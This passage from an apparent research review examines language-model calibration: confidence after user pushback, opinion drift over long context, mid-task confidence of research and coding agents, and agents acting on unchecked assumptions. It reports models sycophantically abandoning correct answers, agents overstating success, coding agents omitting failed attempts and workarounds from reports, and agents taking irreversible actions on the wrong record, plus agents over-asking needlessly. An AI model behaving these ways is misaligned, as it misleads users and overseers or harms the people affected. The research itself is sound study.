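Measurements can conflict even for the same model. Tran found that after a misleading message, the calibration error of Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence on TriviaQA fell from 49.7 to 37.5 points, while Zhang, Li and colleagues found that it rose from 43.58 to 58.23. The fall in Tran's study was not an improvement, because the model was underconfident. It stated 28% confidence when it was right 59% of the time before the message, and 10% when it was right 44% of the time afterward. Both studies found that token probabilities became less reliable. So a claim that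 a model's confidence gets better or worse over a conversation means little without the exact question used to elicit that confidence.

Tran's correction also differs somewhat from a user correcting a file format. The user knows the format of their own file, but someone who names a different answer to a trivia question may be wrong, and the model can't look it up. How confident the model should be after adopting such an answer depends on how often users mislead it. Qwen corrected 65 of its 81 wrong answers (80%) when the user supplied the right one, and gave up 30 of its 119 right answers (25%) when the user supplied a wrong one. If these situations are equally common, about 76% of the changed answers are right, since 80 / (80 + 25) = 0.76. If misleading users are nine times as common, the share is 26%. The conversation looks the same in both cases, so no single confidence figure can be calibrated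 for both groups of users. Training a probe like MTCal only on unsupported objections amounts to assuming something close to the second case.

The most important factor in these experiments was whether the user's message contained an answer. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", the model abandoned 71 right answers and corrected only 12 wrong ones. Telling such a model what is wrong is therefore much better than just saying it made a mistake.

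### What newer models do

Newer models give up right answers less often, but their confidence is a poor predictor of when they will. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, by applying eight rounds of pressure after each question they had answered correctly. The share of later rounds in which a model's answer was right ranged from 86% (Claude 4.5) to 99% (GPT-5.1), but the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.57. CARG, which had helped the small models in Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiment, didn't help these models. Inserting random confidence figures into the conversation worked better than inserting the real ones, which suggests that the real figures carried little useful information.

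A model's confidence in its first answer gives it only partial protection against objections. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed scripted objections about 760,000 times across eleven frontier models. Objections had several times more effect on questions where the model was close to undecided, but questions on which the model was certain still made up about half of the most affected ones. The models that resisted a bare challenge were not reliably the ones that resisted a message asserting the opposite answer, so a single "firmness" score mixes different behaviours.

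After a model changes its answer, it tends to be confident in the new one. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that abandoned a right answer gave the wrong one an average probability of 0.92. Their confidence beforehand only weakly predicted which answers would change, with a median AUROC of 0.62. A wrong answer repeated in the text without attribution swayed models more than one attributed to a named speaker. This fits Tran's finding that models respond more to an answer's presence in the context than to the social pressure around it.

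Stated confidence usually changes very little. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tested models that work with images as well as text, repeating the same assertion three times could make a model abandon a right answer, but no model's average confidence changed by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) examined language models acting as judges of other models' answers. When a challenge made them reverse a verdict, their confidence fell by about 5 points on average and stayed between 70 and 100. It fell in 81% of the reversals, so the direction of the change may be informative even though the change is small. To use it, one would need to know how often confidence also falls when the judge keeps its verdict. In older models, *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) similarly found steeper drops in confidence before answers that changed early, though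 this varied between models.

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) is the only one of these studies to report calibration error turn by turn on 2026 models, but it is weak. Harshavardhan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 neutral follow-up questions, such as a request for more detail. Stated confidence stayed near 100% on factual questions. On open-ended ones, Claude's fell by 9.4 points and GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6. These averages come from only five questions of each kind per model.

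The calibration errors Harshavardhan reports are harder to believe. GPT-5.2's went from 0.355 to 0.196, 0.484, 0.059 and 0.629 over five turns, so the conclusion depends on which turn one stops at. When he asked Gemini the same questions again in a new conversation, its error fell from 0.327 to 0.005. Gemini could not have learned from the old conversation, because the new one contained nothing from it, although Harshavardhan calls the change a natural improvement. The scoring is a more likely cause, especially as a third of the questions had no single right answer.

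Zhang, Li and colleagues found large rises in calibration error, but only in three small models from 2024. Work on newer models makes it likely that confidence is still a poor guide to accuracy after pushback. None of that work measures how a current flagship model's calibration changes when a user makes a correction that the model has good reason to accept.

### Opinions that shift as text accumulates

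Context can also change a model's answers to questions with no single right answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on an issue, then asked again after the models had debated another model, been the target of another model's persuasion attempt, read long texts, or researched a topic on the web.

| Share of positions that changed | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4 |
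|---|---|---|---|
| Debate: stated position | 54.7% | 24.9% | – |
| Debate: behaviour | 40.6% | 40.0% | – |
| Reading: stated position | 13.5% | 18.4% | 27.2% |
| Reading: behaviour | 10.1% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Research: stated position | 1.7% | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| Research: behaviour | 9.9% | 14.9% | 24.7% |

The debates lasted up to ten rounds and concerned moral dilemmas and requests that a model might refuse as unsafe. The reading and research concerned political questions. To measure behaviour, Geng and colleagues gave the model a task in which its choice of tool or action implied a position, as picking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism.

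Calibration can only be measured on questions with right or wrong answers, so these figures don't measure it. Changing one's mind after a good argument can be reasonable, so the figures don't show that the models made mistakes. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation between runs of the same question, although GPT-5's figure of 1.7% after research suggests that this variation is small for its stated political positions.

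Stated positions and behaviour often changed by different amounts. After a debate, Claude's behaviour changed in 40% of cases and its stated position in only 25%, so in some cases its behaviour must have changed when its stated position did not. In longer attempts at persuasion, stated positions shifted within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Asking a model at intervals whether its view has changed could therefore miss changes in its behaviour.

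It is also hard to trace a shift to a specific cause. Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences in the reading material that were most closely related to each political question. For Grok 4 reading conservative texts, the share of changed positions on this smaller set of questions and texts was 90% before the removal and between 83% and 90% with up to 200 sentences removed. The shift seems to come more from the general slant of a long text than from any fact about the issue. A model influenced by the slant of 80,000 words may therefore be unable to state that influence as an assumption the user could check and correct, such as "I assumed the dates put the day first".

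## Confidence during long agent tasks

A research agent can take thirty or more steps to answer one question. If its confidence halfway through predicted whether it would succeed, a user could stop attempts that were likely to fail. A drop in confidence might also reveal a context shift, since confidence ought to fall when something the agent relied on has changed. Both uses require mid-task confidence to predict success even when the context doesn't change, and several studies have tested this by recording both confidence and success.

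### Half-way and at the end

Li and colleagues gave five open-weight models a search engine and a tool that opens and summarises web pages. The models answered 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese counterpart and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model tried each question eight times, with at most 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated a confidence between 0 and 100 with every call.

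The researchers then cut each trajectory at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and computed how well the confidence at that point separated attempts that succeeded from attempts that failed. They used only attempts with at least 11 steps. This table gives the AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over the three benchmarks:

| Model | 20% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
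| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

No measure had a mean AUROC above 0.60 at the half-way point, and none reached 0.70 when 90% of the way through. Measures based on token probabilities did worse than stated confidence throughout. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the half-way AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five measures didn't beat stated confidence alone.

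The models were also far too confident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77.05%, but only 30.77% of the attempts succeeded, and the ECE was 0.4629. At the end, average confidence was 64.99% and the ECE was 0.3422. Both ECE values almost exactly match the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so confidence must have been too high in practically every bin. The ECE fell by about 0.12, which matches the 12-point fall in average confidence. Subtracting 12 points from every halfway confidence score would have lowered the ECE by about as much, without helping anyone tell a good attempt from a bad one. The higher AUROC at the end is the real improvement, because it means that confidence better separated successful attempts from failed ones.

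Part of the half-way gap may come from the main experiment's prompt, which asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information. A model could be right about that 77% of the time and still fail most tasks. The researchers also tested one model with two other prompts, which asked whether continuing along the current path would lead to the right answer. AUROC again stayed low until late in the task. But none of the three prompts asked whether the agent would succeed if it could change its path.

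*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) also finds severe overconfidence in agents that search the web. It attributes this to the noisy evidence that search returns, and reports that verification tools keep agents better grounded.

### Searches that the agent abandons

Li and colleagues attribute the weak half-way figures to path switching, because the agent's early confidence often refers to a search it later drops. In the headmaster example from the first section, the agent was least confident, at 55%, when it made the query that combined the clues and led to the right man. A rule that interrupted the agent whenever its confidence fell below 60% would have stopped it at that query.

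Agents switched 8.5 times per trajectory on BrowseComp, 4.7 times on the Chinese version and 1.3 times on Humanity's Last Exam. They switched at least once in 86.8% of trajectories on BrowseComp, 69.7% on the Chinese version and 36.9% on Humanity's Last Exam.

If switching weakens the link between confidence and outcome, the link should be stronger after the last switch. The researchers measured this link with a rank correlation, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when confidence and outcome rise together perfectly. In the five steps before the last detected switch, the correlation stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after that switch, it was between 0.3 and 0.5.

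Hard questions could produce this pattern if they both cause more switches and make confidence less reliable. To check, the researchers grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how often the model solved them. Between one step before the last switch and five steps after it, AUROC rose from 0.490 to 0.742 on hard questions, 0.539 to 0.821 on medium ones and 0.567 to 0.766 on easy ones. Because AUROC rose in every group, difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

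Confidence might instead become more informative after the last switch simply because those steps are closest to the end, when the agent has often found a candidate answer and started to check it. On Humanity's Last Exam, early confidence predicts little too, even though most trajectories contain no detected switch. However, switches may be more common in the longer attempts that the AUROC figures cover. Comparing steps equally far from the end, with and without a recent switch, would help separate the two explanations.

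Confidence halfway through a task was more useful on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where three of the models reached an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. Only half of the trajectories on this benchmark contained a switch. The researchers suggest that commands alter files and so limit what the agent can do next, whereas an agent can abandon a web search without consequences.

The agent decides to make all these switches itself. The question and its right answer stay the same, so the agent can check whatever it finds last against the same clues. The study doesn't test changes imposed from outside, such as a new goal or an altered tool. If the agent isn't told about such a change, even its final confidence could be as misleading as the reports of success that followed outdated tool calls in *Experience Rot*.

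### Retrying when final confidence is low

If only the final confidence is informative, it makes sense to let the agent finish before deciding whether to intervene. Across the models and benchmarks, 62% of attempts failed on average. The precision and recall that Li and colleagues report translate into roughly these numbers for 100 attempts:

| Treat as a failure if confidence is | Failures caught, of 62 | Successes wrongly flagged, of 38 |
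|---|---|---|
| Below 90%, half-way | 60 | 33 |
| Below 80%, half-way | 38 | 18 |
| Below 90%, at the end | 47 | 6 |
| Below 80%, at the end | 29 | 1–2 |

Halfway through a task, the 90% threshold catches nearly every failure because it flags nearly every attempt. At the end, the same threshold wrongly flags only six successes but misses 15 failures in which the agent was confident.

The researchers compared two ways to act on low confidence. One, AUQ, makes the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence at a step falls below 80%. The other, from *BrowseConf* (2025), lets the agent finish and restarts the whole task if its confidence in the final answer is below 90%, telling it that its previous answer was probably wrong. With up to ten attempts, the *BrowseConf* method was more accurate than AUQ for a comparable number of steps, on both models tested and all three benchmarks. Its accuracy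 also rose with each additional retry. The researchers therefore recommend retrying after completion for this kind of research.

The recommendation suits tasks without lasting effects. Restarting a web search takes only time and money, but if an agent has already sent an email, the email remains sent after a restart. The method also retries only when confidence is low, so if an agent finishes with 95% confidence because it didn't detect that a tool had changed, the method accepts the answer.

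### Warning signs in the trajectory

An agent's steps contain some early evidence of failure that its stated confidence does not reflect. Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp trajectories up to a given point and estimate the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through, the second model's estimates had an AUROC of 0.680, while the agent's own confidence had 0.560. At the end, the agent's confidence was better, at 0.933 versus 0.806.

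A monitor can also learn such patterns from past attempts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains one on final outcomes, and in its published example the monitor raises an alarm at step 13 of an attempt that fails at step 20. *Divergent Paths* (2026) stops an attempt only when the predicted probability of success or failure exceeds a threshold, because decisive steps come at different points in different tasks. With a threshold of 0.8, its predictions were right 74% and 77% of the time on two benchmarks. A calibrated predictor would have been right at least 80% of the time, so this one was slightly overconfident.

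### Coding agents that judge their own patches

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to estimate an agent's chance of success on a whole task. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success before the attempt, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and when the patch (the set of code changes) was finished. This second agent could read the code but not run it.

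| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Under the ordinary review of finished patches, Gemini had the largest gap between predicted and actual success, at 77% versus 22%. Its estimates before the attempt were even further off.

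Estimates fell as the work progressed, but by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. For GPT, the ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, while the AUROC stayed at 0.53. As in the search experiments, calibration improved because the average estimate fell, but the ranking didn't improve. Claude was underconfident 75% of the way through the steps, and its estimate then rose from 17% to 61% once the patch was finished. The agent that reviews a finished patch sees only the task and the changed code, not the difficulties that lowered the earlier estimates.

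In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the estimated chance of success was 45% because the agent might not know the exact internal name the setting required. With a plausible-looking patch in view, the estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed. A user could have looked up the name, but the later estimate was given without mentioning it.

Final estimates were much less informative here than in the search experiments, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58 instead of 0.85. One likely reason is that the reviewing agent couldn't run anything. Li and colleagues found a final AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87 on TerminalBench, where agents run commands and see the output. Retrying whenever final confidence is low would therefore work poorly with a reviewer that only reads the patch.

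Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but slightly more than doubled the cost. For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed, so the reviewer became more pessimistic but no better at finding faulty patches. Correcting GPT's ordinary estimates with a curve fitted to actual outcomes reduced the ECE further, to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so most of the corrected estimates must lie fairly close to the average success rate.

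Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on successful ones, while Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. The larger drops on failed patches may mean that looking for bugs revealed real faults, but the difference between failed and successful patches is not statistically significant for either model. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, so the study provides much stronger evidence of overconfidence than of which remedies work better.

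### A calibrator that reads the whole trajectory

Prompts ask the model for a better estimate. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, instead compute one from the probabilities the model gave to each token during the attempt. They condense these into 48 features, which include how the probabilities change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, what they look like at the first and last steps, and how long the attempt is. A logistic model then gives the confidence:

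c = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of features, w and b are weights learned from attempts with known outcomes, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers chose a simple model because attempts with known outcomes are expensive to collect. When trained on 100 to 400 attempts, the model had lower error and varied less than neural networks trained on the same data.

| Questions | ECE, stated confidence → calibrator | AUROC, stated confidence → calibrator |
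|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 → 0.068 | 0.655 → 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 → 0.102 | 0.593 → 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 → 0.031 | 0.614 → 0.644 |

The large gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes mostly from correcting the overall confidence level, since the ranking hardly improved. On GPQA, the calibrator did improve the ranking. But for calibration alone, rescaling the last step's token probabilities with a single fitted parameter already lowered the ECE to 0.139.

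Trained calibrators sometimes worked on datasets they weren't trained on. One trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, slightly better than the 0.082 of a calibrator trained on HotpotQA. However, the SimpleQA calibrator had an ECE of 0.304 on GPQA, and a calibrator trained on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. Training on seven datasets together helped, giving an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a benchmark of tool-use tasks that wasn't in the training data, although a calibrator trained on GAIA ranked attempts better (an AUROC of 0.686 compared with 0.647).

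These tests change the kind of question between attempts, whereas a context shift happens during an attempt. The poor transfers still suggest a problem, because they show that the same pattern of probabilities can correspond to different success rates in different settings. After a silent change, an agent may also write an outdated call as fluently as a correct one, which would leave a calibrator based on fluency with little to detect. The calibrator as tested also needs a finished attempt before it can estimate confidence.

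### Training confidence against the final outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara trains the agent itself to state better estimates. The agent, based on the small model Qwen2.5 7B, does household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. With every action, it states the probability *c* that the whole attempt will succeed. It tries each task several times, and the outcome Y of an attempt (1 for success, 0 for failure) serves as the label for every step in it. The main reward for confidence is

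r = 1 − (c − Y)²

If an attempt fails, stating 30% confidence earns a reward of 0.91 and stating 80% earns 0.36. If the true probability of success at some step is *p* and the agent states confidence *c*, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². This is highest when *c* equals *p*, so the agent gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. Further terms reward the correct format and discourage the agent from always stating nearly the same confidence or stating extreme values. *The Confidence Dichotomy* also uses reinforcement learning to train confidence, but Hathidara points out that its method scores the current answer instead of the eventual outcome.

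Across four versions of the reward, the ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, with no loss of task success. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence dropped from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts take more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful ones. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054.

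The improvement was larger in the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. The 10% of these steps with the highest confidence led to success 49% of the time before training and 56% to 66% of the time after training.

To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. On this comparison, AUROC in the first three steps was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, with no reliable gain, so the agent had not learned to recognize when an attempt is going wrong. It had learned which tasks it tends to fail, since it became better at ranking different tasks at its first step, before it received any feedback.

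That is less useful for detecting a context shift than a sense of how the attempt is going. If a tool changes at step 12, the task looked the same at step 1, so only that sense could lower the agent's confidence. Hathidara found some early improvement within tasks after retraining the agent on another text simulation, TextWorld. However, an agent trained there only to write its confidence in the right format reached an average AUROC of 0.517 in the first three steps, compared with 0.506 for the one trained on outcomes, so the outcome reward may not have caused the improvement.

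### Do the repairs hold when something changes?

Neither the trajectory calibrator nor outcome-trained confidence has been tested with a change during a task. Both learn partly from how often the agent succeeds, which a change can alter. If an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks and a tool update cuts that to 10%, an estimate calibrated before the update will be 10 percentage points too high on average until it is recalibrated on new outcomes.

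Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, changed the agent instead and kept the tasks the same. Cao trained an outcome predictor on programming attempts by nine of ten models and tested it on the tenth, holding out each model in turn. Overall, predictions of success were only about 2 points too confident. For GPT-5 mini, however, their confidence was about 97%, but only 78% of those attempts succeeded. Correcting for that model's lower success rate still left a gap of about 14 points. Predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar gap of 11 points. A predictor can therefore be well calibrated on average across new agents but poorly calibrated for a particular one, although a second benchmark didn't confirm these two errors.

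*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) includes two kinds of tool change that a more direct test needs. It renames some tools without changing how they work, and gives others new behaviour, described in their documentation, under a familiar name. A well-calibrated agent's confidence should fall only slightly when a tool is renamed if the agent can still use it, and should fall more when a tool's behaviour changes if the agent tends to miss the change.

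Robotics research has come closer to such a test. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates whether a robot-control model will complete its task, and the researchers tested it with different objects, layouts, camera positions and lighting. The estimates remained informative, but each change was in place from the start of the task, and the researchers first recalibrated the method on examples from each changed setting. Recalibrating this way after a silent change would require someone to notice the change and record how attempts turn out under it.

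## What a stated assumption tells the user, and how often models give one

The user is often the one who notices a silent change. A user who has just exported their sales data from a new program may know that the dates now put the month first, but this only helps if they also know that the model's code depends on the order. If the model has stated which order it assumed, the user can see at once that the new dates don't match.

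### One confidence figure or two

Suppose an answer depends on an assumption A, such as that the dates in a file put the day first. Then

P(correct) = P(correct | A) · P(A) + P(correct | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose the code is right 90% of the time if assumption A holds and 10% of the time if it doesn't. When the model is 95% sure of A, its confidence in the code should be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. If a change lowers the probability of A to 40% but leaves the code and the two conditional probabilities the same, confidence should drop to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42.

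A user who is told "90% if the dates put the day first, 10% if not" can apply their own probability that the day comes first. If they know that the month comes first, the chance that the code is right is 10%. If they are told only "86%", they can't revise the number, even if they know exactly what has changed.

An estimate of 86% given without the assumption may still be calibrated on average over many such tasks, but it is 76 points too high for the tasks where A fails. If the model states the assumption, the user can check whether A holds for their own task.

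A model might instead say "I'm 86% sure, assuming that the dates put the day first." If the 86% already allows for a 5% chance that the assumption is false, the probability that the answer is correct must be between 85% and 91% if the assumption is true, but could be anything from 0 to 100% if it is false. A user who knows that the assumption is false therefore learns only that the 86% no longer applies. That is often enough, because they can correct the assumption and ask again.

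The formula also helps to decide which assumptions are worth stating. When P(A) falls, the drop in confidence equals the drop in P(A) times the difference between the two conditional figures. In the example, P(A) fell by 55 points and the difference was 80 points, so confidence fell by 44. With conditional figures of 87% and 85%, confidence would have fallen by about one point, and the user could have ignored the assumption. The assumptions worth stating are those that make a large difference, could well be false, and concern something the user knows better than the model.

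A model can easily make poor choices about which assumptions to state. For example, it might say that the file has a header row but omit what it assumed about the dates, or list that assumption 14th out of 20. It might also repeat an assumption that has since become false.

There is some evidence that coding agents leave important information out of their reports, which may omit failed attempts, workarounds and departures from the requirements. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) used 1,172 questions about 30 repairs that had passed hidden tests to compare the reports and the user's instructions with the full record of what the agent did. The full record allowed 34.8 percentage points more of this information to be recovered, and it was better for 28 of the 30 repairs. The gap was just as large for information that two other models had labelled useful to a supervisor, so the agents weren't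 only leaving out trivia. However, the study covers more than assumptions and doesn't isolate changes imposed from outside.

### When an agent may act on an assumption

An agent acting on a user's behalf also relies on assumptions, and some actions can't be undone. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for when an agent may go ahead. They start from the linguistic theory of presuppositions, which are claims that a request takes for granted. For example, "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits the description.

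The agent's evidence σ is the set of all possible states of the world that could have produced what it has observed. If a claim is true in every one of those states, the evidence settles it. If it is true in none, the evidence refutes it, and otherwise the claim is open. An action *a* is "licensed" if every claim φ behind it meets at least one of three conditions:

- **Settled (σ ⊆ φ):** the agent has seen that the claim holds, for instance because a complete search found one reservation.
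- **Resolved (φ ∈ Q ∩ V):** the agent asked the user about the claim (Q), and the user either confirmed it or explicitly authorised the action anyway (V).
- **Disclosed (φ ∈ D):** the agent told the user about the claim while the action could still be undone.

Disclosure is a form of assumption-flagging, which means telling the user what the model assumed so that they can correct it. In 63% of the runs where the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B cancelled one of two matching reservations, it mentioned the other one, but by then the cancellation was permanent and it was too late for the user to correct the choice.

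The standard doesn't consider how likely a claim is to be false. If one customer in a thousand shares a name with another and the search tool shows only the first match, the agent has to ask a thousand times to catch one case. That may be reasonable before cancelling a flight, but it is excessive before renaming a file. The agent could instead weigh the burden of asking against the probability and severity of a mistake, but this requires a good estimate of that probability, which agents often lack. The standard requires no such estimate, but it leads to more questions.

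### The reservation test

Zhao and colleagues then tested what agents do when two records fit a request. They wrote 16 tasks like the Sophia Silva one, each with a search tool, a tool for opening a record, and one irreversible action. The system prompt stated only the agent's role. They varied what the search returned and ran each agent 80 times per version.

Nobody could answer a question in these single-turn tasks, so acting on either of two matching records always violated the standard. The table gives the share of runs in which agents acted. The 36 earlier agents used models from many companies, and the other three used the newest Claude and GPT models available to the researchers.

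| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One match exists, and the search shows it | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Two exist: first match only | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Two exist: first match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| Two exist: first match, with this limit in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
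| Two exist: first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two exist: both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The earlier agents acted in 54% of runs when given a count of two and in 20% when given a full list, although both show equally clearly that the presupposition is false. Most of the agents could report the count when asked about it separately, yet most of that group still acted in at least a quarter of runs. Chao and colleagues found something similar with expired facts about users. Models recognised that the facts had expired when asked directly, but accepted them when a request relied on them.

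Earlier agents were much more cautious when they had opened the second record, acting in 8% of runs compared with 74% when they hadn't. The agents chose whether to open it, so part of this difference may be because careful agents were more likely to do so. The newest models opened it every time. Claude Opus 5.5 then described both reservations and asked which one to cancel.

Agents can also be too cautious. One line added to the system prompt told agents to ask if a description fits more than one record. It reduced acting on a counted second match from 54% to 9%. But with this line, 16 of the 36 earlier agents acted in at most a quarter of runs even when there was only one reservation and so nothing to resolve. Only seven used the instruction selectively. An agent that raises a doubt every time is no more help to a user looking for the real doubts than a list of 20 assumptions.

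### When the agent cannot see the difference

With only the first match in view, even the newest models acted almost as often on two reservations as on one. Zhao and colleagues prove that this has to happen when nothing the agent can read differs between the two situations. Let α be the probability that the agent acts before asking its first question, and let w and w′ be two worlds, one with a single reservation and one with two. Then

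|α(w) − α(w′)| ≤ TV(P, P′)

P and P′ are the probability distributions over what the agent reads and does in each world up to that point. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of outcomes. Because the agent chooses each step based on what it has read so far, the two distributions are identical if every search returns the same results in both worlds. TV is then zero, and the agent acts equally often in both. A warning in the system prompt can only make it act less often in both worlds.

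For the same reason, an agent can't adjust its stated confidence for a change that leaves no trace in anything it can read. But it can still state its assumption. It can write "I took this to be her only reservation" just as easily whether or not the change happened, and Sophia Silva would know whether that was true.

Software often leaves out this kind of information. The researchers surveyed 418 lookup tools, many of them built for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. Of the protocol and toolkit tools that limit how many results they return, 40% didn't indicate that more might exist. Usually the underlying service had supplied that information and the tool had dropped it.

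### Actions that can be undone

If an action is reversible, the agent can act first and tell the user its assumption afterwards. The researchers tested this with 13 of the earlier agents. They stated in the tool's description that the action could be undone, and they added a tool to restore the record. Several agents that had held back now acted more often. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second match, 11 told the user about another match in at most half of those runs.

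So the undo button made agents bolder, but most of them still didn't disclose what they had assumed. The measure of disclosure is rough, since it checks whether the final message contains both record numbers or a word such as "two", "both" or "another". The newest Claude and GPT models weren't in this test, so their good results on permanent actions don't show whether they would disclose an assumption after a reversible action.

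### Assumptions that the user states

Users can state assumptions too, which sometimes leads an agent to check them. In another set of tasks, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and adds "It is empty," but the folder's record shows that it contains one item. Zhao and colleagues ran these tasks with and without the user's claim. Among 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the claim was true, stating it reduced deletions and similar actions from 67% to 28% of runs when it was false, and raised them from 83% to 95% when it was true. The agents also looked at the item itself about three times as often when the user made a false claim.

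(Without the claim, deleting the folder wasn't necessarily wrong, since the user had never said that it was empty.)

A statement about a different record had the opposite effect. When the user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and the search counted two, the 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on a single match acted 78% of the time, up from 65% without the statement. Across all 31 agents tested, the rise was smaller and could be due to chance. For one model, GLM-4.7, the statement reduced the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 79% to 5% and raised the share in which it acted from 9% to 95%.

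The researchers suggest that earlier agents check a claim about the record they are about to act on but take the user's word about any other record. So stating an assumption to an agent doesn't guarantee that the agent will check it. The newest models never acted on a false claim in either kind of task when the tool showed a count or the records themselves.

### A question that the user cannot answer

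Raising a doubt is useful only if the user can resolve it. The researchers also adapted the retail tasks of tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one making the request, and the lookup tool returned only the first match.

When the wrong customer came first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in 262 of 1,131 conversations. In 211 of those, the agent hadn't questioned the account first. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed the wrong customer's account in 18 of 80 conversations, because nothing in the lookup indicated that there was a second customer.

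Across these runs and others with an added warning, the two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt, none of them after an answer that identified the right account. In ten cases the user's answer fitted both customers, and in the other four the user told the agent to carry on with an account the agent had described as verified. In two-thirds of the tasks, the simulated user knew only a name and a postcode, so they couldn't know the answer to "Is this your account?"

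The researchers fixed this by changing the lookup tool to ask for a street address whenever several customers matched. When the simulated user knew the address, agents made no changes to the wrong account and completed about as many tasks as when only one customer matched. Similarly, an assumption is easiest to correct if it concerns something the user knows. Telling a customer "I assumed you live at 503 Elm Avenue" is more useful than giving them an account number.

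### How often models name an assumption

In all of these tests, the relevant information was missing or hidden from the start, and nothing changed during the task. The same is true of *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which removed the thing that its questions referred to. Five models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases and answered in the rest. When a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version of a question, it got only the complete one right in 97 cases and only the incomplete one right in 20. Answers to the incomplete questions relied on a guess about what the question meant, but the study measured errors and requests for clarification, not whether the model stated its guess.

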